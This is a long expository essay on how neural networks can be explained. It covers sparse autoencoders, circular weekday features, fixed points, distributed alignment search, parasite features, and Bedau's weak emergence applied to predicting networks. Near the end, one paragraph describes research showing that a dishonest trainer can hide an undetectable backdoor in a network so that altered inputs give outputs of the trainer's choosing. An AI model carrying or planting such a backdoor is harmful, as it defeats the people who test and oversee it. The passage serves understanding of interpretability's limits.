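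To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on 49,152 directions from the first, representing each one with about four components from a set of 2,304. The second autoencoder split a direction for Albert Einstein into components for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the components, a language model picked the right original direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the components accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so many of those directions probably contain something the components miss. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size of an autoencoder to suit the task.

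Autoencoders vary with size, and the 96 that Gerasimov and colleagues trained also differed when only their random starting weights changed. A more basic limitation is that the loss depends only on the activation patterns, so deleting every later layer of the network wouldn't change it. A sparse autoencoder can therefore suggest what a pattern consists of, but finding out whether the network uses those pieces requires a separate experiment.

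### Circles and curves

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. The days of the week repeat, so a line from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighbouring days at opposite ends. If the days are placed on a circle, about 51° apart, with Monday at 0°, adding two days means rotating by about 103°. This rotation moves Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43). It also moves Sunday to Tuesday, so the end of the week needs no special rule.

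A circle can be described by two coordinates, so we need a reason to count it as one two-dimensional feature rather than two one-dimensional features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give a test in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude are roughly independent, and a text's "breed of dog" feature splits into breeds that exclude each other. The circle of days meets neither condition. Its coordinates are not independent, because a horizontal coordinate of 1 means that the vertical one is 0, and they do occur together, because both are nonzero for most days. Real data never meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting them.

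Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidate multidimensional features. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, because using one direction for each day is sparser than using two coordinates for every day. The researchers therefore grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activation patterns from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, had circles for days and months. Interventions on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that both models used them for arithmetic with days and months.

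The circle also seemed to represent time continuously, because mentioning an early hour moved a day's pattern towards the previous day and mentioning a late hour moved it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. The clock time shifted the patterns around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

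Gupta and colleagues then moved the pattern for a day part of the way towards a neighbouring day's pattern and asked the model to predict an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The prediction hardly changed. Moving the pattern the same distance along a different direction, the part of the difference between late and early hours that lay off the circle, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. They also moved a pattern around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The later layers barely responded to steps near each of the seven days but responded strongly to steps in between. Patterns from ordinary text also clustered around the days, leaving the gaps empty. The model therefore appears to have seven separate states arranged in a circle. This is consistent with using the circle for arithmetic, because adding whole days always leads from one of the seven points to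 another.

Other quantities, such as the number of characters on a line, take many more values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives chunks of text, not single letters, so it has to compute how many characters are already on the line, how long lines in the text usually are, and whether the next word will fit. Its representations of the character count lay along a curve that wound through about six dimensions. Each sparse autoencoder direction was active over a range of counts, and together the directions covered the curve.

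Attention heads compared the count with the line width by rotating one curve relative to the other. A simplified version with a circle shows why a curve is useful here. Let each character correspond to 2°, so that a width of 80 lies at 160°. For two points at angles $a$ and $b$ on a circle of radius 1,

$$\cos a \cos b + \sin a \sin b = \cos(a-b)$$

so multiplying their coordinates and adding the products gives a value that depends only on the gap between them. If a head rotates the count by 10°, the value peaks when the count is 75, and the head signals that about five characters are left. A head that rotates it by 40° signals about twenty. If the count and the width were plain numbers on a line, their product would simply keep growing as the count grew. The model then represents the space left and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so one weighted sum is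 enough to tell whether the word fits. This is among the most complete accounts of a computation over curved representations in a commercial model, but it explains a single narrow skill.

### Paths through state space

In a recurrent network, such as Elman's word-predicting network, the hidden pattern at one moment is part of the input at the next. The activity therefore traces a path through the state space, and the shape of these paths can explain what the network does. David Sussillo and Omri Barak introduced the standard method in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). They looked for fixed points, which are patterns that the network would keep forever if its input stayed constant. In a network that moves from pattern $h$ to pattern $F(h)$ at each step, these are the patterns for which

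$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h) - h \rVert^2$$

is zero. A computer can find them by starting from many patterns that occur in normal operation and adjusting each one to make $q$ smaller. Places where $q$ is small but not zero are also informative, because activity lingers there.

Near a fixed point $h^*$, the behaviour of even a highly nonlinear network is almost linear:

$$h_{t+1} - h^* \approx J\,(h_t - h^*)$$

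where the matrix $J$ contains the rates at which each unit's next activation changes with each unit's present one. Along some directions $J$ shrinks small deviations, and the activity returns to the fixed point. Along others it enlarges them.

A one-unit network can show the idea. At each step, its activation changes from $x$ to $\tanh(2x+u)$, where $u$ is an input and tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. With no input, the fixed points are about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. A small deviation from 0 doubles at each step, while a small deviation from either of the others shrinks to about a sixth. The unit can therefore store one of two values, with 0 as the boundary between them. If it rests at −0.96, a brief input of 1 raises its activation to −0.72, which is still below the boundary, so it falls back to −0.96. A brief input of 3 raises it to 0.80, and it then settles at 0.96.

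Sussillo and Barak trained a much larger network to remember three such values at once, each set by the latest pulse on a separate input. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lay between them, and most of these pushed activity away along only one direction, towards one memory or another. An input pulse carried the activity past one of these unstable points, after which the activity settled into the new memory. This explanation covers all the units together and doesn't assign a separate role to any of them.

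Researchers later tested how general such accounts are. In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared thousands of recurrent networks with different designs. The geometry of the patterns varied with the design, but networks trained on the same task often had the same layout of fixed points and routes between them. In 2024 Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and Sussillo studied single networks that had learned many tasks and found that the tasks shared dynamical building blocks, such as a group of stable points for storing a direction. Gupta and colleagues use a related idea in their sensitivity measurements of a language model, with depth in place of time. They measure how much a small change at one layer grows or shrinks by a later layer.

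Fixed points explain less when a network's input changes too quickly for its activity to settle, and they don't show which connections keep a state stable. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Li and colleagues recorded from a motor area in both halves of the mouse brain while mice waited to make a movement. When the researchers briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity soon returned to its usual course, but when they silenced both sides, activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. The stability came partly from the connection between the two halves, and finding this out required dividing the system into parts as well as following its activity over time.

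### Matching patterns to an algorithm

All the methods so far begin with the network's activity and look for structure in it. Distributed alignment search begins with a guess about the algorithm the network follows and looks for the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate it with a small network that should answer yes only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units,

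$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and it answers yes if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) reaches this, with a total of 1.88.

The proposed algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then checks whether both are 1. We can test this by swapping a variable between two runs. If the algorithm runs on (0, 1) but takes its first variable from a run on (1, 1), it should output yes. When we make the same swap with the network's first hidden unit, that unit's activation is 0.60, from the run on (1, 1), and the second unit's is 0.94, from the run on (0, 1). The total is 1.54 and the network outputs no, so the first hidden unit is not the first variable.

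However, the weights rotate the inputs by 20°, so rotating the hidden patterns back by 20° gives two coordinates that equal the inputs. Swapping the first coordinate turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating (1, 1) forward by 20° gives unit activations of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs yes. The network therefore encodes the variable as a direction across both units.

In a trained network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so the method learns it:

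1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions for the variable.
2. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and record the activation pattern of each at that layer.
3. Apply the same rotation $R$ to both patterns.
4. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base pattern with those of the source pattern.
5. Undo the rotation and run the remaining layers.
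6. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap.
7. Repeat for many pairs, adjusting $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch while the network's own weights stay fixed.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If every possible intervention has matching effects on both, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simplified causal model that is true of it.

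Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a network that took two pairs of objects and judged whether the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Their proposed algorithm first decides whether each pair is equal and then compares the two answers. With 16 units in the first hidden layer and eight dimensions for each variable, the method reached 100% accuracy. A search through groups of units reached only 60%, and the groups of units closest to the learned directions reached 73%. They also tried to split the subspace for "the left pair is equal" to find a part that represented the first object. This did no better than chance, which showed that the network represented the relation without representing the objects there.

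In a second experiment, the language model BERT was trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, as "a man is in a car" follows from "a man is in a taxi". The search found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word implies the other. But this subspace could be split into representations of the two words, with accuracies of up to 98%. The subspace represented the two words, from which later layers could still compute the relation, so a perfect score does not always identify what a subspace represents.

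The search requires a good guess about the algorithm, and it doesn't explain how earlier layers compute the variable it finds. Researchers also have to choose the number of dimensions, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this. Finally, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that many algorithms can match the same network, so more than one guess may succeed.

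### When any algorithm fits

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible function, not just a rotation, to recode a pattern. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden patterns and that, at every layer, some pattern leads to each possible output. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's steps.

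If each input has its own hidden pattern, the pattern identifies the input, so a complicated enough mapping can assign to it the values that the algorithm's variables would have for that input. A swap produces a new combination of values, which the mapping has to turn back into a hidden pattern. It can send the combination to any pattern from which the remaining layers produce the output that the algorithm requires, and we assume that at least one such pattern exists. The match is then perfect, but it is the mapping that carries out the algorithm's computation.

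Sutter and colleagues also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checks the order of the names to decide which to output. With an eight-layer mapping, the algorithm matched a language model with 410 million parameters almost perfectly throughout training, and even before training, when the weights were still random. The model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 training steps. With linear mappings, the match improved roughly in step with the model's performance.

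This is a bigger problem for explanations by patterns than for explanations by units. Variables can be matched to only a limited number of groups of units, so a close match is informative, but a pattern can be recoded in unlimited ways. If an untrained network matches the algorithm as well as a trained one does, the match is not evidence of what training has produced. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had made a similar objection to philosophical theories of computation, arguing that if any mapping is allowed, the claim that a physical system carries out a computation is trivial.

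The most common restriction is to allow only linear mappings. Much evidence suggests that networks often represent things linearly, and later units can easily read linear representations because they compute weighted sums. But some networks represent things nonlinearly. In 2024 Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences stored each symbol's identity in a direction and its position in the size of the activation along that direction. A linear search could miss such a variable. Another option is to report how complex a mapping must be to reach a given accuracy, as researchers had tried to do for classifiers that read information from hidden patterns. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

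Requiring a mapping to work on new cases is a more promising restriction. One learned mapping failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were not in its training data. Geiger and colleagues emphasize success on new cases in their 2025 paper on computational explanation. They accept that a network implements any algorithm that some mapping can match to it, because the mapping gives full control over the network, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes or faces match in kind. If the child uses the general algorithm, we should expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. A mapping built case by case gives no reason to expect this.

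### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that linear mappings can also mislead. It describes how a mapping can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that steers the output. For example, suppose a network computes 27 + 64. Let $c$ be a coordinate that is 1 if the last digits add up to ten or more and −1 otherwise, and suppose that no later layer uses it. Let $s$ be a coordinate that is normally 0. If $s$ goes above 1.5, the later layers add ten to the answer, and if it goes below −1.5, they subtract ten.

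We can recode the pattern using $c$ and $s - c$, which is a linear and reversible change. For 27 + 64, $c$ is 1 and $s - c$ is −1. For 18 + 11, where nothing carries, $c$ is −1. Replacing the first sum's $c$ with the second's while leaving $s - c$ alone makes $s$ equal to −2, so the answer falls from 91 to 81. We would expect this result if $c$ were the network's carry, but the network never used $c$. A pure rotation could not produce this result here, because if $c$ changes by 2, swapping one rotated coordinate moves $s$ by at most 1.

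The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear change in just two dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, this found an apparent carry where rotations alone had failed. But with those two dimensions removed, the model still got 98.8% of two-digit sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Llama must take account of the carry somewhere, since its answers are correct, but apparently it does not depend on these two dimensions. This is strong evidence but not proof, because other parts of the model could have compensated. The same method could also link the carry to adding numbers other than ten. In another model, Pythia-1b, it linked the gender of a sentence's subject to whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

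A plot of the two dimensions also distinguished the parasites from genuine features. For subject-verb number, a genuine feature, each sentence's pattern already lay in the region that produced the right verb form. For the parasites, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. Sutter and colleagues point out that right angles are only one sign that two directions are unrelated. A successful swap is therefore necessary but not sufficient for identifying a feature. Researchers also need to know whether the network combines the two directions without intervention.

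### What would count as a part

A holist could object that all this is still decomposition, with new kinds of parts. An autoencoder divides a pattern into directions, and distributed alignment search assigns each variable to a subspace. The objection is largely correct, but it is only a problem for someone who thinks that distributed networks have no useful parts of any kind. It applies less well to fixed points, because a fixed point is a state of the whole network, and the network can't be in two of them at once. Dividing the state space into regions around fixed points decomposes what the network can do rather than the network itself.

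Treating directions as parts of a network raises a difficulty that treating units as parts does not. The designer chose the units, but a space of two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, all of which exist in the same sense. We therefore need a reason to call any particular direction a part.

A structure may be a better candidate for explaining a network if it reappears when someone trains the network or the autoencoder again. By this standard, the region that Gerasimov and colleagues found is a better candidate than the unstable directions inside it, and the layout of fixed points is better than the exact patterns. But a structure can also recur just because the training data contain it. Gupta and colleagues cite work showing that statistical regularities in text can produce similar geometry, and that a model may represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the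 circle to compute anything.

Causal use is therefore a stricter standard, provided that it means use in normal operation. Swapping the apparent carry in Llama changes the answer, but the model adds almost as well without it. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component performs, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged. A parasite would be less likely to pass such a test, because the mapping was trained only to produce the right final output.

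A third standard is whether the new parts give a shorter description. Each pattern in GPT-2 Small consists of 768 numbers, and the autoencoder with 49,152 directions uses about 42 directions to describe it. At eight bits per number, the original pattern takes 6,144 bits, while naming 42 directions and giving their strengths takes about 1,000. Writing down the directions themselves takes some 300 million bits, so the total description becomes shorter only after about 60,000 patterns. The autoencoder therefore gives a much shorter description of the activity, though an inexact one. It may not give a shorter description of what the network does, because that also requires rules for how the directions affect one another.

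The standards can also favour different descriptions of the same thing. The weekday circle appears in several models, and interventions by Engels and colleagues indicate that two of them use it for arithmetic. There is good reason, then, to count the plane containing the circle as part of those two models. At least in Llama 3.1 8B, there is no good reason to count the continuous ring as well, because no one has found a use for the points between the days, and seven positions in a plane describe the same behaviour more simply.

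## Derivable in principle, known only by simulation

Some language models represent the days of the week as seven positions in a plane. Nobody has found such a short description for most of what large networks do, and the only dependable way to learn what they will do is to run them. The philosopher Mark Bedau's account of weak emergence covers properties of this kind, which follow from the facts about a system's parts but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step.

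### Weak emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) considers a system S whose small parts change according to a rule D, the microdynamic. A macrostate P is a property of the whole that consists entirely of the states of the parts. P is weakly emergent if and only if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". Simulating the system means applying D repeatedly and checking whether P holds. If D is deterministic and nothing enters from outside, the only external condition is the starting state. Otherwise, the external conditions also include every outside influence and chance event, such as the random order in which the units of the eight-unit memory network update.

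Bedau (2003), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, restates the definition for properties that a whole can have but its parts cannot. Such a property is weakly emergent if it can be derived from all the micro facts (the rule, and the states and positions of the parts), but only by simulation. Being a circle is a property that only a whole can have, since no single point is a circle. It isn't weakly emergent, though, because anyone who knows that all the points of a figure are equally far from one centre can infer the shape at once.

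Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are.

Some patterns are easy to predict. A two-by-two block of living cells never changes, because each of its cells has three living neighbours and no dead cell beside it has more than two. A glider regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. If nothing gets in its way, we can know that it will have moved a million cells diagonally after four million steps without computing those steps.

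The R pentomino also has five cells, but it grows irregularly, scattering debris and gliders. As far as Bedau knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to apply the rule and watch. The growth stops after 1,103 steps. Apart from departing gliders, the remaining patterns fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells and either stay the same or alternate between two shapes. The limit on the R pentomino's growth is therefore weakly emergent.

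In a simpler system that Bedau calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell becomes a square with $(2t+1)^2$ living cells after $t$ steps, so one multiplication gives the number after 1,103 steps, which is 4,870,849. Both systems consist only of cells following a local rule, but only in Spreading Life can we work out the rule's effects without simulating every step.

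### A fact about the system or about us

Bedau argues that even an intellect like the one Laplace described, which could work out the whole future from the present, would have to go through all 1,103 steps of the R pentomino, though much faster than we do. Our inability to predict the pattern is therefore not just a result of our limited intelligence. Weak emergence depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, not on whether anyone has found one. If someone later discovers a shortcut, the property was never weakly emergent.

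Whether a system's behaviour has a shortcut is an objective matter, even though the definition of weak emergence mentions derivations. Similarly, the length of the shortest road between two towns doesn't depend on who knows the road or how fast they drive. According to Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Wilson objects that the notion is still merely epistemic, because a property that only simulation can reveal may be nothing over and above the micro facts. But this objection shows only that weak emergence adds nothing to what exists beyond the micro facts, which Bedau already accepts.

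The physicist Stephen Wolfram has a closely related idea, computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no computation reaches its outcome faster than the process itself. Bedau equates this with weak emergence. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, gives an example of a reducible process, in which bacteria each divide in two every generation. Starting from one bacterium, a program that adds each new bacterium separately needs $2^n-1$ additions to reach generation $n$. A program that doubles the total needs $n$ steps, and one that computes $2^n$ by repeated squaring needs a number of steps proportional to $\log n$. For 20 generations, the three programs need 1,048,575 additions, 20 doublings and five multiplications.

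### What counts as "only by simulation"

Showing that no shortcut exists is very hard, whereas showing that one does takes only an example. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino's fate can be derived only by simulation. He relies on the empirical evidence that nobody has found another way.

Evidence of this sort can mislead. Wolfram studied rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black, and white otherwise. From most starting rows, the result looks random. But after two steps, a cell's starting colour has returned to it through both neighbours and cancelled out, so its new colour depends only on the starting colours of the cells two places away. The same cancellation happens at 4, 8 and 16 steps, and at every later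 power of two. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places away was black at the start, and white otherwise. Comparing those two cells therefore gives the same answer as the 524,800 cell updates needed to simulate it.

Conway proved that patterns in the Game of Life can work as a general-purpose computer, so no single method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. This doesn't rule out a shortcut for the R pentomino or any other particular pattern. It also doesn't serve Bedau's purpose, because he needs facts that simulation can establish, and a simulation of a pattern that never settles would run forever without giving the answer.

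It is not always clear what counts as simulation. Even the R pentomino's derivation is not pure simulation, because after step 1,103 someone still has to argue that the remaining blocks will never change and that the departing gliders will never hit anything, which no number of further steps could show. Other methods are hard to classify. In 1984 Bill Gosper described a program for the Game of Life that stores what happens to blocks of cells and reuses the results whenever the same block recurs. In patterns with enough repetition, it can skip huge numbers of steps.

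Bedau accepts that there is a spectrum, from properties with easy shortcuts to those that would take an infinite simulation. Paul Hovda proposed measuring a property's place on it by the amount of computation needed to derive the property, but Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that Hovda found this amount depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step. This is less of a problem for artificial networks than for systems in nature, because a network's operations provide a natural unit of computation. It is usually enough to ask whether another method gives the same answer with far fewer operations.

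### Predictions that are good enough

Tabatabaei Ghomi objects more generally that computational irreducibility, on any reading, rules out prediction only by the highest possible standards. If it means that no method works for every starting state, some methods may still work for many of them. If it means that no method has a better order of growth than simulation, simulation's advantage is guaranteed only as the number of steps goes to infinity. And if it means that exact prediction is intractable, an approximate prediction may still be quick.

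Real predictions are always approximate, and some are more accurate than others. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2006 that merging neighbouring cells can turn an apparently irreducible system into one with simple, predictable behaviour. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that Bedau faces a dilemma. If weak emergence requires only that exact and complete prediction be impossible without simulation, then every physical process is weakly emergent and the idea is trivial. If the standard is lower, irreducibility no longer guarantees that prediction is impossible.

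The objection succeeds against the guarantee, but approximate predictions can be easy because they leave out whatever was interesting. One of the coarse descriptions Tabatabaei Ghomi mentions is Rule 0, which turns every cell white. That outcome is easy to predict but gives very little information about the underlying cells.

The first half of the dilemma is also weaker for artificial networks. We can know a network's weights exactly, unlike the state of the weather, and running a copy gives the same output apart from small rounding differences. Exact prediction is therefore a reasonable standard, and sometimes a necessary one, because a program with one wrong character may not run.

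The objection has more force when we want to know only what kind of thing a network will do, as we often do. Bedau discusses a variant of the Game of Life in which a cell is born or survives only if it has exactly two living neighbours. Almost any starting pattern grows into a spreading, random-looking mess. Anyone who has seen this happen a few times can predict it, though not the state of each cell. Bedau still counts the growth as weakly emergent, because this prediction generalises from earlier runs instead of deriving the result from the rule. Much of what people know about large networks is likewise generalised from watching how they tend to behave.

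### Separating patterns from noise

Berenstain thinks Bedau's definition is too broad. A grid that starts in a random state may pass through other random states and end in one. The final state may be derivable only by simulation, but no one would want to call anything in it emergent. Berenstain therefore also requires the macrostate to be algorithmically compressible, meaning that it has a complete description shorter than a list of every cell.

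For example, a grid of 144 cells takes 144 bits to record cell by cell. If only 28 are black, one can number all the possible arrangements of 28 black cells and record the number of this one. That takes about 100 bits, so the grid is compressible. The example also shows a weakness of the condition, since any sparse grid would meet it, even one whose black cells are scattered at random.

Another difficulty arises if we measure compressibility by the length of the shortest program that produces the pattern. The state of the R pentomino after 1,000 steps has a very short description, consisting of the five starting cells, the rule and the number 1,000. So does every later state, however messy it looks, although computing a state from its description can take a long time. The condition therefore excludes noise that was already in the starting state, but not noise that the rule generates from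 an orderly start.

Berenstain is right that being hard to derive does not make a property interesting. Bedau agrees, and regards most weakly emergent properties as unimportant. For a network, it is better to ask which predictions are hard to make without running it. The answer differs for the output on one input, the behaviour over all inputs, and the result of training.

### Predicting one output

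A simulation takes more computation the further ahead it runs, but a pass through a layered network ends at the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, one pass takes roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications, about two per weight. A person doing one a second would need 500 years, but a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. Human slowness doesn't matter under Bedau's standard, so the pass is already a short computation, and a shortcut would have to be even shorter.

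Shortcuts exist for some networks and inputs, such as the symmetrical rows in the symmetry network, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt that a dramatic one exists for every network. A unit with a threshold of −1.5 and weights of −1 from two other units is off only when both are on. Such a unit is a NAND gate, and any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates. A shortcut for predicting the output of every network would therefore also predict the output of every logic circuit.

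In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that evaluating logic circuits is P-complete. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "P-complete" means that evaluating circuits is in P and that every other problem in P can easily be translated into it. If many processors working together could always evaluate a circuit in very few successive steps, however many layers it had, they could do the same for every problem in P. Computer scientists do not expect this to be possible.

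This result has limited importance for a network with a fixed number of layers. Llama has 32 layers, which is already a fairly small number of successive steps, and many operations within each layer can happen at once. The result matters more for recurrent networks and for language models writing long texts, where each step depends on the one before. It also doesn't rule out reducing the total amount of computation. Smolensky held that an exact prediction must start from the units, but for a particular input it may not need all of them.

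### Predicting behaviour over all inputs

One pass through a network gives its output for one input. To show that the network never does something, we may need to consider every possible input, and the number of possible inputs grows very quickly with the number of input units. A network with 100 on-off input units has about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible inputs. At a billion passes a second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years.

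A small network shows why a general shortcut is unlikely. Suppose we are looking for values of three on-off inputs that meet three conditions:

- $x_1$ or $x_2$ is on.
- $x_1$ is off or $x_3$ is on.
- $x_2$ or $x_3$ is off.

A separate hidden unit can check each condition. The unit for the second condition can have a weight of −1 from $x_1$, a weight of 1 from $x_3$ and a threshold of −0.5, so that it is off only when $x_1$ is on and $x_3$ is off. An output unit comes on if all three hidden units are on. Of the eight possible inputs, only (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) turn it on.

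We can build such a network for any list of conditions like these, and some input will turn its output on exactly when all the conditions can hold together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but an efficient way of always finding one would also solve thousands of other problems in scheduling, routing and design that nobody has managed to solve efficiently in decades of trying. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of networks with a common modern activation function is also NP-complete.

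Finding a network's working parts can be just as hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, 2024) proves that many versions of this problem are intractable for ordinary layered networks, including finding a smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output on a single input. Many versions remain intractable even when certain features of the network or circuit are small, or when an approximate answer is enough.

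More modest versions are tractable, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one indispensable unit. Suppose a network has 1,000 hidden units, and its output changes if we remove them all. We list the units in any order and keep only the first 500. If the output is still correct, we try the first 250, and if it is wrong, we try the first 750. After about ten such tests, we find a point in the list where adding one more unit makes the output correct. The units up to and including that one form a circuit in which the last unit is indispensable. However, the circuit may include hundreds of units that do nothing useful, and a different order may give a different circuit.

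We can also lower the standard by asking how often a network fails instead of whether it ever does. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random produce no failures, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate for inputs drawn the same way is below one in a thousand. But this still relies on running the network, and we learn little about inputs chosen to make it fail.

### Predicting what training will produce

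In training, a computer applies a simple rule many times. This learning rule is the microdynamic, and the external conditions are the starting weights and the examples in the order they arrive. The simulation can take months.

For some very small networks, we can work out the trained weights without running a single training step. Suppose a linear network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, with weights $u$ and $v$, so that an input of 1 gives an output of $uv$. We train it to output 1, starting from $u = 1.25$ and $v = 0.25$. Every small training step changes $u^2$ and $v^2$ by almost exactly the same amount, so $u^2 - v^2$ stays at 1.5. When training ends, $uv = 1$. The only positive weights that meet both conditions are $u \approx 1.41$ and $v \approx 0.71$.

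Nonlinear networks rarely allow anything this simple. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that a suitably constructed network, trained one example at a time, can learn anything that any efficient learning algorithm can. A general shortcut for predicting the result of training would therefore have to work for a very wide range of learning procedures. In 2024 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein mapped which settings, such as the size of the training steps, let small networks learn and which made training break down. The boundary between them was fractal, with new detail at every magnification across more than ten orders of magnitude. Near that boundary, a tiny change in a setting can determine whether the network learns.

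Even when training reliably succeeds, the way the network solves the task may be unpredictable. Coltheart, in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, distinguishes a network's designed architecture, which is its layers and connections, from its functional architecture, which is how the trained network does the task. The designer has to discover the functional architecture after training, and it may depend on the random starting weights and on choices the designer made for convenience.

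Coltheart's example is a network that Plaut and McClelland trained to read about 3,000 English words aloud. About 700 of these were exceptions such as "pint", whose pronunciation doesn't follow the usual rules. The researchers found no evidence of hidden units that specialised in exceptions. But the network had only 100 hidden units, far too few to give each exception its own. Coltheart suspects that a larger network might have divided the task differently.

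### Worst cases and typical cases

A result such as Katz's shows that no method can be efficient for every network unless every NP-complete problem has an efficient solution. The hard networks behind such a result can be artificial ones that encode puzzles, and a trained network might be much easier. Suppose a symmetry detector has 100 inputs instead of six, with weights that double from one input to the next in each half and have opposite signs in the two halves. Someone who notices this pattern can prove in a few lines that the detector is right for all $2^{100}$ input patterns. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve instances with millions of variables because practical problems have structure that solvers can exploit.

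A trained network is not necessarily easy to predict. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor in a network so that certain altered inputs produce whatever output the trainer wants. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody who can only query the network could feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor. The worst case is therefore relevant whenever someone may have deliberately made a network hard to predict. Ordinary trained networks may have structure that makes prediction easier, but how much they have is an empirical question.

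### Whether a working network explains anything

Even if we can predict a network only by running it, we might claim to understand it because we know every step that leads to the output. Psychologists argued about a similar claim in the 1990s. Many had trained networks that behaved like people, and they wanted to know whether such a network was a theory of the behaviour. McCloskey (1991) argued in *Networks and Theories* that networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories.

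Green (1998), in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, argues that each entity in a good theory plays a specific role. Mendel introduced a gene for each trait, and without it his theory could not have predicted how that trait is inherited. By contrast, there is probably no particular reason why a network includes any given unit. A network with 326 units may predict people's behaviour well, but one with 325 or 350 would probably do so too, and nobody would conclude that the mind has 326 corresponding parts.

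Green imagines a historian who trains a network on the circumstances of past uprisings, and the network correctly predicts which ones became revolutions. When asked what its 72 hidden units represent, the historian can only say that together they are a distributed representation of the political situation. According to Green, the historian has learned very little about revolutions. In *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, Green (2001) mentions a similar case with a real network. After learning 80% of the standard transformations of propositional logic, such as turning "if p then q" into "not p or q", the network got the other 20% right. Yet Green could not describe the activity of its hidden units in logical terms.

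Goldsmith (1998) replies in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* that Green has looked for the theory in the wrong place, because scientists propose theories and networks are tools that help them do so. For Goldsmith, the important terms in a connectionist theory are ideas such as attractors, the stable patterns towards which a network's activity moves, rather than "unit 123".

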